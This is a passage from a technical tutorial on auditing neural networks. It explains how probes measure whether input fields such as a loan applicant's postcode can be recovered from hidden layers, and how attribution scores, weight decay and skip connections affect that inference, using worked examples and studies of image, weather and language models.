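If V contains every possible reader, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, it can be much lower. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has full mutual information with the plain text but is useless to a reader who can't break the code.

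V-information doesn't obey the data processing inequality, so processing can increase it. Decrypting a message, for example, adds no mutual information but increases the information an ordinary reader can use. A later layer can likewise make a field easier to read than it was in an earlier one, so an auditor who finds no readable postcode in layer 3 still has to check layer 4.

A hidden state can contain usable information that the network does not use. According to *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), it is an open question how the recoverable part of a hidden state relates to the directions a model relies on for prediction.

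### Recoverability as held-out R²

For a numerical field, the usual score is R², the share of the field's variance that a probe's predictions explain. Let aₙ be the true value for applicant n, âₙ the probe's prediction and ā the average. Then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (a_n - \hat a_n)^2}{\sum_n (a_n - \bar a)^2}.$$

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The applicants in this sum must be *held out*, meaning the probe didn't train on them, because a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. A bad probe can score below 0 on held-out data. For a categorical field, such as a raw postcode, accuracy or log loss replaces R².

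Xu and colleagues show that the best linear R², multiplied by the variance of the field, equals the V-information for linear readers that predict a bell curve of fixed width.

In the loan model, it is possible to work out R² by hand. Suppose income, age and postcode are independent and equally spread out. The best linear probe on the two hidden activations gets these scores, next to the attributions from earlier for one applicant and a baseline of zeros:

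| Field | Attribution | R² of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Age | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Postcode | 0.05 | 1.0 |

Income accounts for four fifths of the variance of 2·income + age, and age accounts for the rest. Postcode has an activation to itself, so it is the easiest field to recover even though it has the lowest attribution.

Changing the weight from 2 to 2.001 leaves the linear probe's R² for income at 0.80, although a probe that reads the last digits would now get an R² of 1. Linear R² therefore avoids the problem that made mutual information misleading.

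R² also depends on who is in the data. If the bank's applicants had incomes half as spread out, the R² for income would fall from 0.8 to 0.5 with the same network. Comparing two layers therefore requires using the same applicants for both.

### How strong the probe should be

A linear probe predicts the field as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Least squares finds the best weights directly, without a training run that might fail. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can find fields that the layer encodes nonlinearly, but it has more settings to choose and more capacity to memorise its training data.

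Researchers disagree about which kind of probe to use. Some want the simplest probe, so that a good score reflects what the layer contains rather than what the probe can compute. Others want the strongest one available, because a weak probe underestimates how much information the layer contains. Hewitt and colleagues instead treat the choice of probe as a hypothesis about how the layer stores the property.

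If a linear probe recovers postcode on new applicants, the auditor has enough evidence to say that postcode is recoverable from the layer. A failed linear probe is much weaker evidence that postcode has gone, so before telling the bank that it has, the auditor should try probes at least as strong as any model the bank might build on the layer. Even if those fail too, the result covers only the kinds of probe the auditor tried.

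### Three controls

A high R² can come from the architecture, the probe or the other fields, and each possibility has its own control.

Running the same probe on an untrained network with random weights shows how much of the score comes from the architecture alone. Random weighted sums of the inputs often preserve much of the information in them, so if the probe does equally well on the untrained network, the score can't be credited to training. The trained layer still contains the field, though, so an auditor who worries that someone might reuse the layer should care about the raw score.

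To test a probe, the experimenter shuffles the field values so that they no longer match their activations, then trains the same kind of probe again. Its score should be close to zero. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* used this check on decoders with an added nonlinear part. It set a target in advance of a shuffled score below 0.1 in at least 90% of 60 cases, but only 58% met it. The paper's main results use linear decoders, partly for this kind of reason, and it treats differences smaller than about 0.01 as too small to trust.

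The third control matters most when fields are correlated, as they nearly always are in a bank's records. Suppose postcode has a correlation of 0.6 with income. A probe given only income can predict postcode with an R² of 0.36. If a probe on the hidden layer also gets 0.36, the layer may contain only income. So the auditor should train another probe to predict postcode from the other fields alone.

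Subtracting income's score from the layer's score can mislead. If income and postcode have a correlation of 0.8, and the layer holds only the part of postcode that income does not predict, then income alone gives an R² of 0.64 and the layer alone gives 0.36. The difference is −0.28, even though income and the layer together determine postcode exactly.

Hewitt and colleagues' *conditional probing* solves this. It gives one probe both the known variables B and the layer h, gives another probe B alone, and compares their performance:

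$$\text{Perf}([B;h]) - \text{Perf}([B;0]).$$

In the example this is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, which is the part of postcode that only the layer supplies.

Hewitt and colleagues developed conditional probing to study properties of words, using the model's input representation of each word as the baseline B. In the language model RoBERTa, ordinary probing suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word itself fades, while information derived from context remains accessible much deeper in the network.

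For input fields, B would be the other columns of the record. If salary always equals income, the conditional score for salary is zero when the layer carries a perfect copy of it, because the copy adds nothing beyond income. Even with this control, no probe can show which column the layer got its numbers from. The score may also be too narrow for a discrimination audit, because it excludes the part of postcode that can be predicted from income, and a new model can exploit that part just as easily as the rest.

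### Recoverability across nine image networks

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* measured held-out R² for nine convolutional networks trained to classify photographs. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image, and each filter reads only a small patch of the layer's input, so the experiment used patches. For each layer, it took one patch from each of 40,000 images, computed the layer's output for that patch, and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch from the output. It then computed R² on patches from 8,000 other images.

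Among layers whose filters cover more than one pixel, R² started near 1.0 and ended between 0.1 and 0.4 in seven of the nine networks. In MobileNetV2, it fell only to 0.66. In EfficientNet-B0, it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 between the last two layers.

These scores compare each layer's output with that layer's own input, not with the original photograph, so an R² of 0.2 in the last layer doesn't mean that a fifth of the photograph is left. A late layer could score 1.0 while containing nothing of a field that an earlier layer had dropped, because the field was already missing from the late layer's input.

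The best predictor of R² was *effective compression*, which is the number of independent directions needed to cover 98% of the variation in the input patches, divided by the number of output channels. Its rank correlation with R² ranged from −0.55 to −0.91 across the networks with enough layers to analyse. For example, four layers of ResNet50 all turn 1,152 input numbers into 128 outputs, but their R² values were 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. Their effective compression was 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, so the layer with the least varied input was the easiest to invert.

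Training made little difference to how much the layers preserved. The experiment compared each trained layer with a randomly weighted one that read the same patches, and included four more networks trained on smaller image collections. The average gap in R² ranged from −0.10 to +0.04, and in 10 of the 13 networks the trained layers preserved slightly less than the random ones. This control randomises one layer at a time, so it doesn't measure what a wholly untrained network would preserve.

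An R² for a whole patch can also be high when the layer has lost a single field, because R² weights each part of the input by its variance. If one field has a variance of 99 and another has a variance of 1, a layer that keeps the first and discards the second still scores 0.99. In calculations for one ResNet18 layer under low noise, the trained filters carried 206 bits about their input and random filters carried 261. In two deeper layers, the trained filters again carried less information than random ones but had the higher R², because they gave more weight to the directions with the most variance. An auditor checking whether a layer still contains a particular field, such as postcode, therefore needs a probe for that field.

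### Five named weather variables

In *Tracing the Unlabeled Storm*, Anirudh, Sandeep and Kodamana (2026) trained a neural weather model on the storm systems of the South Asian monsoon. Its input fields were humidity, east-west wind, north-south wind, geopotential and outgoing longwave radiation (the heat the Earth emits to space). The model is a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, which learns mainly by predicting its own internal representation of later days.

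After training, they froze the network, averaged its activations over the area around each storm, and used linear probes to predict the average value of each variable there. These are the R² scores on years that the network had not seen:

| Variable | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Geopotential | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Longwave radiation | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Humidity | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| North-south wind | 0.68 | 0.67 |
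| East-west wind | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The nonlinear probe was the best of 24 configurations on a separate set of years, but it was not significantly better than the linear probe for any variable and was significantly worse for humidity. This is fairly good evidence that these averages are available in linear form. The probes did not test for finer detail, such as where in the area the air is most humid.

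It is less clear how much of each score reflects the variable itself. Humidity and north-south wind are correlated in the monsoon because winds from the south bring moist air, and their probe directions overlap. A humidity probe may therefore partly measure the wind. Anirudh and colleagues used an untrained network as a control only for predicting future rainfall, where it scored an average R² of 0.05, compared with 0.18 for the trained network. An untrained network might do much better on the five variables, since they are its direct inputs.

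They also retrained the system without each variable in turn, except longwave radiation, which they needed to locate the storms. Leaving out north-south wind raised the rainfall forecast error by 1.8%, and leaving out any one of the others raised it by less than 1%. Although geopotential was the easiest variable to recover, it was one of the least missed when left out, perhaps because a retrained network can get much of the same information from the other four.

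## What a high or low score implies in a network without skip connections

In a network without skip connections every hidden layer is a cut, because every path from input to output crosses it. The output then depends on the input only through that layer's activations:

$$F(x) = g(h(x)),$$

where h computes everything up to the chosen layer and g computes everything after it. Patching the layer with activations from a run with a different postcode therefore changes the output exactly as much as changing the postcode itself. Apart from its sign, a field's replacement score is its through-layer effect at every hidden layer, so an auditor who only wants to know how much postcode influences approvals through layer 3 needs no further measurement. It is harder to say whether someone could recover postcode from layer 3.

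### What a nonzero score proves

Take two inputs x and x′ that differ only in field i. If the layer's activations are the same for both, the later layers receive the same numbers and must produce the same output:

$$h(x) = h(x') \;\Rightarrow\; g(h(x)) = g(h(x')) \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) = F(x').$$

Without skip connections, a change to a field can change the output only if it also changes the activations in each hidden layer. A nonzero replacement score therefore means that the layer responds to that replacement. A nonzero gradient means that it responds to small changes in the field near this applicant's values. A nonzero integrated gradients score means that it responds to the field somewhere on the line from the baseline to this applicant. A nonzero Shapley value computed from a fixed baseline means that it responds to the field for at least one combination of the other fields' values.

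These rules all give a score of zero to any field that has no effect on the function, a requirement that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the *dummy* axiom. Any rule that satisfies this axiom supports the same inference.

Shapley values can give a nonzero score to a field that the network ignores, which breaks the axiom. This can happen when the calculation fills in missing fields with values that fit the known ones, because the ignored field may be correlated with fields the network uses. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) recommends drawing the missing fields independently of the known ones, which gives an ignored field a score of zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the expectations behind the two versions agree only when the fields are independent, so an auditor needs to know which version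 the software computes.

Proving that a layer depends on a field does not show that the field can be recovered from that layer. Suppose a and b are independent fair coin flips, coded 0 and 1, and a late hidden layer has a single unit equal to |a − b|. Changing a always changes this unit, so a can have a large score. But whether the unit is 0 or 1, a is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so no probe on this layer can do better than guessing. A probe that was also given b could recover a exactly.

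### How the score combines writing and reading

By the chain rule, the gradient for field i is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial g}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

The factor ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ measures how strongly unit j depends on the field, and ∂g/∂hⱼ measures how strongly the output of the later layers depends on unit j. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026) uses this decomposition at any complete cut. A skip connection around the layer would add another term.

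A large gradient can come from strong writing, strong reading or both. If an engineer multiplies a unit's activation by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10, the write strength rises tenfold and the read strength falls tenfold, but the output and the gradient stay the same.

Sundararajan and colleagues require attribution methods to satisfy *implementation invariance*, which means that two networks that compute the same function must get the same scores, however they compute it. This requirement makes sense for explaining outputs, but it means the scores alone can't determine what a hidden layer contains. For instance, adding a copy of postcode that later layers don't read changes no gradient or integrated gradient.

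### A worked example with three fields

Let fields a, b and c be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The network has four hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = 0.1a,\quad h_2 = 5b,\quad h_3 = c,\quad h_4 = c,$$

$$F = 20h_1 + h_3 - h_4 .$$

The output simplifies to 2a. If all three fields equal 1 and the baseline is 0, all five rules described earlier assign a score of 2 to a and 0 to both b and c.

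Now suppose a probe reads each unit with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1, which could stand for limited precision. Let wᵢ be the list of weights that carry field i into the four units. No two fields share a unit here, so the best linear probe achieves

$$R^2_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\lVert w_i\rVert^2 + 0.1^2}.$$

For a this is 0.01/0.02, for b it is 25/25.01, and for c, which has two units, it is 2/2.01.

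| Field | Write weights | Read weights | Score | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 0.50 |
| b | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.9996 |
| c | 1 and 1 | 1 and −1 | 0 | 0.995 |

Field a has the highest score but is the hardest to recover. This depends on the noise, since a noiseless probe could recover a exactly by multiplying h₁ by 10. The zero scores for b and c would be misleading even without noise.

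The R² depends on the length of the write-weight vector wᵢ, whereas the score is the dot product of wᵢ with the read weights (20, 0, 1, −1). This dot product can be zero however long wᵢ is.

### Unread directions

Field b scores zero because no later weight reads h₂. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives the general definition, which uses the null-space of the next weight matrix W: the changes δ for which

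$$W(h+\delta) = Wh.$$

In the example, these are the changes that satisfy 20δ₁ + δ₃ − δ₄ = 0. They form a three-dimensional subspace of the layer's four-dimensional space. Whenever a layer feeds a narrower one, changes in some directions have no effect on the narrower layer. If 512 units feed 128, those directions span at least 384 dimensions.

A direction that later layers do not read matters to the auditor only if the activations vary along it, which sometimes happens in trained networks. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) reports around 14 such directions among the principal components of one network's middle layer, over five training runs. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) finds that exceptionally large activations in language models, up to 3,920 in one model, occur in coordinates that later weights hardly use. Those models have skip connections, and the coordinates are not input fields,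 but the finding shows that a large activation does not necessarily have a large influence.

### Cancelling paths

Field c fails for a different reason. The output reads both of its units, but with opposite signs. To measure such cancellation, Shu takes the contribution tⱼ that passes through each unit and computes

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\big(\sum_j t_j\big)^2}{\sum_j t_j^2}.$$

The contributions for c are 1 and −1, so the ratio is 0. The ratio for a is 1. Every contribution for b is zero, so its ratio is undefined. An auditor who can see each unit's contribution would therefore notice c but miss b.

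Exact cancellation is easy to build by hand, but trained networks may cancel only partly. Shu edited the backgrounds of pet photographs and measured how the edits affected a classifier's output through its last hidden layer. That layer is a cut, even though the network has skip connections further back. The ratio between the effects through units with positive output weights and those with negative ones was 0.906, or 0.619 with blurred photographs. The two groups' effects partly cancelled, but some of the background's effect still reached the output.

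Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, found nearly complete cancellation in a plain network that classifies handwritten digits. They split integrated gradients into contributions from single paths. For each path, they multiplied the rates of change along it and averaged the product over the line from the baseline. The contributions of all the paths from an input add up to its integrated gradient.

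Liu and colleagues examined a unit in the first of three hidden layers that was highly active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for 3. Its 16,384 paths to that output had large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled. The positive and negative totals were similar in size to those for the digits 8 and 9, where the unit had a large net effect. They selected this unit partly because its activation and contribution were poorly correlated, so the result shows that cancellation occurs but not how often. The example is a hidden unit, but the contributions of an input field's paths can cancel in the same way.

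Changing the attribution rule can fix some cases. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced the RevealCancel rule, which considers positive and negative influences separately within a unit. In the earlier example of a loan limited by the smaller of two amounts, RevealCancel splits the credit equally, as Shapley values do. But the function 2a doesn't depend on c, so any rule that satisfies the dummy axiom must give c a score of zero.

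### Weight decay can remove unused fields

A trained network might never look like the three-field example. Most training includes *weight decay*, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. A weight of 5 on a field that the output ignores adds to this penalty without improving any prediction.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, make this precise. Let ℓₙ be the loss on training example n, N the number of examples and λ > 0 the strength of weight decay. If training has reached a point where the gradient of the total loss is zero, the first-layer weights W satisfy

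$$\sum_k W_{ki}^2 = -\frac{1}{N\lambda}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial \ell_n}{\partial x_i}\,x_{n,i}.$$

The left side is the squared write strength of field i. The right side is a form of gradient times input for the loss, averaged over the training data. If the output does not depend on a field, every term on the right is zero, so the first-layer weights on that field must also be zero.

Suppose the correct answer in the three-field example is 2a, and we train the network to convergence with very slight weight decay. The theorem then implies that the network carries neither b nor c through its hidden layer. The write and read weights for a must have a product of 2, and the weight decay penalty is smallest when they are equal, at about 1.41 each. The R² for a rises from 0.50 to 0.995 and falls to 0 for b and c, so the two rankings now agree.

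Without weight decay, this need not happen. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, use an earlier result that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) preserves any imbalance between adjacent layers of a linear network. For field a, the difference between the squared read and write weights would stay at 20² − 0.1² = 399.99 throughout training. Weight decay makes the difference shrink exponentially.

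Once the layers are balanced, a deep linear network with one output keeps only one combination of its inputs, with each field weighted by its gradient. Such a network could replace the loan model for ordinary applicants, since the model computes 2·income + age + 0.1·postcode for them. If the fields are independent and have equal variance, the R² in the balanced network would be 0.80 for income, 0.20 for age and 0.002 for postcode. The original loan model has the same output and attribution scores, but its R² for postcode was 1.0.

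In ReLU networks, the exact relation between first-layer weights and gradients can fail. Tansley and colleagues show that it fails for max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), although the two fields still tie on both measures. They also trained ReLU networks on a target that depended on only 5 directions of a 20-dimensional input. The first-layer weights came to concentrate approximately on those directions, and the match was closer with more data.

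Training time is a bigger obstacle. Some of their runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and weight decay of 10⁻². At those settings, an unread weight takes about 690,000 steps of plain gradient descent to halve, or more than 21,000 passes through their 2,048 examples. They trained for 60,000 passes, but a bank might stop training as soon as its predictions stop improving.

The theorem also concerns the whole training loss, whereas an auditor usually computes attribution for one output. If the bank's network predicts both approval and a credit limit, and only the credit limit depends on postcode, weight decay would not be expected to remove postcode from the shared layers, because the network uses it to predict the limit. Postcode would have zero attribution for approval but could still be easy to recover from those layers.

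### Noise and narrow layers

Noise in training could align later layers too. Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, argue that noisy gradients spread activations along directions that affect the loss, while weight decay shrinks them in every direction. If the two effects balance, activations vary most in the directions to which the loss is most sensitive, and don't vary in directions that have no effect on it.

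The experiments support this most strongly for later layers and heavier weight decay. The alignment was weaker in early layers, so a field that the output ignores could persist longest there. The theory also assumes that training has stabilized and that activations and gradients have nearly constant size.

A narrow layer pushes the network more directly to discard fields it doesn't use. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) defines a representation as *sufficient* if it keeps all the input's information about the target, and *minimal* if no sufficient representation keeps less information about the input. *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017) gives conditions under which the sufficient representations least sensitive to irrelevant variation are exactly the minimal ones. *Information Dropout* (2016) aims for such representations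 by adding noise to a layer during training and penalising the information that gets through.

We can test the argument by replacing the four hidden units with one noisy unit. The noise has standard deviation 0.1, and the signal's variance is at most 1. If the unit carries only a, the best prediction of 2a has a mean squared error of 0.04. If it carries a and b equally, the error is 2.02, so minimizing the error strongly favors dropping b.

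If the layer has two units, one for each field, and the same limit on their total variance, splitting the variance equally raises the error only from 0.04 to 0.08. Without that limit, the network can make a so large that the noise hardly matters, and it can keep b without increasing the error. Noise therefore removes unused fields only if something also limits the layer's capacity, such as its width or a penalty on its activations.

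The most influential fields aren't always the easiest to recover from a hidden layer, even when the layer keeps only what the output needs. Let a, b and e be independent fair coin flips with values 0 or 1, and let the layer be a single unit equal to the output, 5|a − b| + e. The unit's value is 0, 1, 5 or 6, which is always enough to determine e but gives no information about a. Yet with a baseline of zeros, the average absolute replacement score is 2.5 for a and 0.5 for e.

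Minimality may not remove postcode either. The results about irrelevant variation apply to *nuisances*, which affect the input but carry no information about the target. If repayment rates differ between areas, postcode is not a nuisance, and a layer that predicts repayment well will be correlated with it even if the bank never gives the network that field.

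## How skip connections change the inference

If a hidden layer is a cut, meaning that every path from input to output passes through it, a field can't influence the output without changing that layer. Skip connections can stop a layer from being a cut, and most large networks have them. In those networks, what an auditor can infer from a high attribution score depends on where the skip connections start and end.

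### Three skip designs

The most common design puts an additive skip around every block, so the whole residual stream between two blocks is a cut but the output of a single block is not. In a transformer, each layer adds to the stream the outputs of several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the output of a small multilayer perceptron (*From Concepts to Components*, 2025). An auditor who finds no postcode in one head's output has therefore learned little about whether the stream carries it. Even the stream at one token's position is not a cut, because later heads can copy the postcode from another position.

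Some recent networks change the contents of the stream. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) reviews two such designs. Hyper-Connections give each token several parallel streams, and a cut must include all of them. Attention Residuals replace the running sum with a weighted average of earlier outputs, so a late block can read an early block's output directly. A cut must then include every stored output that later blocks can read. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that reduces the number of stored outputs by grouping its layers in eights. A cut through this model must include the partial sum for the current group as well as the outputs stored from earlier groups.

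A U-Net's early layers shrink the grid and its later layers enlarge it again, while long skip connections carry fine detail from an early layer to a late one. The weather model ArchesWeather has this structure. According to Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, its first 4 blocks run at full resolution, the next 24 on a coarser grid and the last 4 at full resolution again. A skip connection concatenates the output of block 4 with the enlarged output of block 28, so a field can reach the forecast without passing through the coarse blocks.

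Other networks link the input directly to the output. *GraphCast* (2022) introduced a weather model of the same name that forecasts hundreds of variables up to ten days ahead. The network inside it computes only a change Y over the next six hours, which the model adds to the current weather X:

$$X_{t+1} = X_t + Y_{t+1}.$$

ArchesWeather does the same for 24 hours and also has a long skip. Microsoft's Aurora has long skips but predicts the new weather directly. *VeinCast* (2026) adds a quarter of its network's output to the current weather, then softly limits the result.

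With an input-to-output skip, the attribution depends heavily on which output is being explained. If the temperature in Zurich is 15 degrees and the baseline is 10, the skip alone adds 5 degrees to the current temperature's integrated gradients score for the next temperature, even if the network doesn't use temperature at all. To learn about the hidden layers, an auditor should compute the attribution for Y instead.

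### A field that never enters the hidden layer

The earlier three-field example had four hidden units, h₁ = 0.1a, h₂ = 5b, h₃ = c and h₄ = c. Add a fourth independent field d, also with mean 0 and variance 1, and let a skip connection carry it straight to the output:

$$F = 20h_1 + h_3 - h_4 + 2d = 2a + 2d .$$

The inputs, the baseline and the probe's noise are the same as before. The last column gives the through-layer effect of raising a field from 0 to 1.

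| Field | Score | R² from the hidden layer | Through-layer effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 0.9996 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0.995 | 0 |
| d | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Fields a and d have the same score under all five attribution rules, but the hidden layer carries no information about d. The nonzero score for d still proves that either the hidden layer or the skip connection responds to d.

A skip also makes a zero score less informative. If we add a fifth hidden unit equal to d, with an output weight of −2, the output no longer depends on d, so d's score falls to 0 and R² rises to 0.99. Yet raising d only in the hidden layer's input lowers the output by 2. In a network without skips, a zero replacement score would rule out this effect.

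Two networks can make the same predictions even if only one of them carries a field through its hidden layer. The bank's modified loan model adds 0.1h₂ + 0.3·postcode to the score, with h₂ equal to postcode. A second model that drops h₂ and adds 0.4·postcode directly gives every applicant the same score and the same attributions. The R² for postcode in the hidden layer is 1 in the first model and 0 in the second.

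Weight decay favours the model without h₂. Suppose a field has a skip weight s and a hidden route with write weight w and read weight v, so that its total effect is T = s + wv. If T is at most 1, the penalty s² + w² + v² is smallest when the skip carries the whole effect. For larger effects, the skip carries 1 and the hidden route carries the rest. Postcode, with an effect of 0.4, would eventually disappear from the bank's hidden layer, though its attribution would stay the same. This calculation covers only linear effects. If postcode mattered only in combination with income, a linear skip couldn't replace the hidden route.

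### What a residual stream keeps

Skip connections around blocks can preserve input fields that the output doesn't need. A plain network loses a field unless every layer passes it on, but the skips in a residual network pass it on automatically. The field then disappears only if a later block cancels it or adds enough other signal to hide it.

A residual stream might have two coordinates, one for income and one for postcode. If its 20 blocks read and write only the income coordinate, and the output reads only that coordinate, postcode has an attribution score of zero. A linear probe still recovers postcode perfectly at every depth. To remove it, a block would have to read postcode and subtract it from the stream.

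A field can also become harder to recover when blocks add other values to its coordinate. If four blocks each add an independent value with the same variance as postcode to the postcode coordinate, the R² for predicting postcode from that coordinate falls to 1/5. A wide stream has more dimensions in which to keep fields separate.

Weight decay can still shrink the weights that write postcode into the stream. It has less room to do this in a language model, because a token that doesn't affect one prediction may be essential for another, so the model still needs the weights that write it. An auditor should therefore be more reluctant to infer from a low attribution score that a field is absent from the hidden layers in a residual network than in a plain one.

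*Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) suggests that transformers may carry more of their input than they need. A language model receives one token and must predict the next, yet its skip connections carry the received token forward. The experiments weakened the skip at one of 12 layers at a time, and also let a model learn where to weaken it. Suppressing a skip completely made training worse. The model that learned where to weaken its skips mainly weakened the one at the final layer. It matched or exceeded the ordinary model's accuracy, and its input and output representations were less misaligned. This fits the idea that the last skip carries input information the prediction doesn't need, although better training dynamics could also explain the accuracy.

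### Four paths through two blocks

To see how a field's influence divides among routes, take a stream with a single number and two blocks:

$$r_1 = r_0 + B_1(r_0), \qquad r_2 = r_1 + B_2(r_1).$$

By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dr_2}{dr_0} = (1+B_1')(1+B_2') = 1 + B_1' + B_2' + B_2'B_1' .$$

The four terms correspond to four paths: around both blocks, through block 1 only, through block 2 only, and through both. If B₁′ = 0.5 and B₂′ = −0.4, the terms are 1, 0.5, −0.4 and −0.2, and the gradient is 0.9. The paths that avoid block 1 contribute 0.6 of this, so an auditor who examined only block 1's output would miss two thirds of the influence. (Attribution methods that follow a field through the network measure such shares.)

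The expansion also shows that a field can be present in the stream after block 1 but have no effect after block 2. If B₁′ = 1 and B₂′ = −1, block 1 doubles the response to the field and block 2 cancels it, so the gradient is zero. If instead B₁′ = −1, the stream after block 1 no longer responds to small changes in the field, and the gradient is zero regardless of block 2.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, extended this picture to any number of blocks. Each new block doubles the number of paths, so n blocks give 2ⁿ. They argued that the paths behave somewhat like an ensemble, a group of separate networks whose predictions are combined. Deleting a single block from a trained 54-block image classifier hardly changed its accuracy, unless the block was one of the few that reduce the image's resolution. Deleting any layer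 from a 15-layer network without skip connections reduced its accuracy to chance.

They then measured the gradient along randomly chosen paths and multiplied the average for each path length by the number of paths of that length. Almost all the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. A network trained on a random 23 of its 54 blocks at a time reached an error rate of 5.96%, not significantly different from the 6.10% reached with ordinary training.

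This suggests that most of a field's influence in such a network avoids most of the blocks. However, the estimate uses only the size of each path's gradient, not its sign, so it doesn't account for paths that cancel. The paths also aren't separate networks, because a path can depend on blocks it skips. In the two-block example, the path through block 2 alone uses the slope B₂′ at r₁, and r₁ depends on block 1.

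Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, replaced the analogy with a formula. They multiply each block's output by a factor λ and expand the stream in powers of λ:

$$R(z) = z + \lambda\sum_i B_i(z) + \lambda^2\sum_{i<j} B_j'(z)\,B_i(z) + \dots$$

The two-block term contains the slope of block j times the output of block i, so it is only a linear approximation to running one block after the other. The term z comes from skipping every block. If the network's input and output stages are also linear, apart from constants, this term gives a linear model that connects the fields directly to the output. In that sense, an ordinary residual network already contains an input-to-output skip like the one that carries d.

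### Influence patterns in BERT

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, tried to find the most important of these paths in a trained language model. A *pattern* π is a list of points inside the network, beginning with an input token and ending with the output. It covers every path that visits those points in order. Its influence is the product of the gradients between successive points, averaged over inputs z on the line from a baseline to the actual input:

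$$I(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_z \prod_i \frac{\partial \pi_i(z)}{\partial \pi_{i-1}(z)} .$$

BERT has far too many paths to check individually, at least 10¹¹ per sentence at the finer of the two levels studied. Lu and colleagues therefore used a greedy search:

1. Start with only the input token and the output, so the pattern covers every path between them.
2. Try each token position in the first layer, and add the one that gives the pattern the most influence.
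3. Repeat for each later layer.
4. Between each pair of chosen positions, choose either one attention head or the skip connection around attention.

The search selects one path for each token. This path isn't guaranteed to be the best, but for 100 tokens from a grammar task, it beat an average of 999.96 out of 1,000 random paths.

They ran the search on six grammar tasks and a sentiment task. Four grammar tasks tested whether BERT scored "is" or "are" higher in sentences such as "the author that the guard likes is young", and two tested pronouns such as "himself" and "themselves". Each grammar task had 1,000 sentences, and the sentiment task had 220 short texts. The output to explain was the difference between the model's scores for two answers, such as "is" and "are". The grammar model had 6 layers with 8 heads each, and the sentiment model had 12 layers with 12 heads each.

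Skip connections made up 75.4% of the nodes in the final patterns. In sentences about farmers, for example, the subject's influence passed along skip connections through most of the network, then through one attention head in the last layer.

The 75.4% figure counts nodes on selected paths, not the share of information that goes through skips. The search compares the skip with one head at a time, so it can choose the skip even when attention carries more influence in total. For example, if the skip carried 30% of the influence in every layer and eight heads shared the other 70% equally, each head would carry 8.75% and the search would choose the skip every time. The selected paths also accounted for only 14% to 21% of the positive influence in the grammar tasks and about 1% in the sentiment task.

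An intervention gives better evidence that the selected paths need their skips. Lu and colleagues kept only the nodes on paths from tokens that favoured the correct answer, and set the rest to zero. Accuracy was between 0.56 and 0.89 across the seven tasks. When they replaced each skip on these paths with all the attention heads in that layer, accuracy fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, roughly chance.

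The accuracies are harder to interpret because the search used the correct answers. On gender agreement, the cut-down model scored higher than the full model (0.89 versus 0.73), probably because the researchers had removed influences that favoured the wrong answer.

The experiments follow the influence of tokens, not named fields, and they don't test what a probe could recover along the way.

### The dispute over attention rollout

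A simpler way to follow tokens through a transformer uses its attention weights, which set how much each position takes from every other position. *Attention rollout*, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced, first combines each layer's attention matrix W with the identity matrix I, which stands for the skip:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I .$$

It then multiplies these matrices from the first layer to the last. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) shows with a small example that each entry of the result is a sum over every path between two positions, where each path contributes the product of its weights. The path that uses only skip connections has a weight of 0.5 per layer, or about 0.0002 after 12 layers.

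The factor 0.5 comes from treating a layer as V + WV = (I + W)V, then dividing by 2 so that each row of weights adds up to 1. But a real attention block transforms V before adding the result to the residual stream, and its output can be much longer or shorter than the vector carried by the skip connection. If the output is a tenth as long, equal weighting greatly exaggerates attention's contribution. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) calls the equal contributions an "unjustified assumption".

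*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) instead used vector lengths to measure the balance in 32 variants of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. According to *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, this analysis found that the skips and normalization largely cancel the mixing between tokens.

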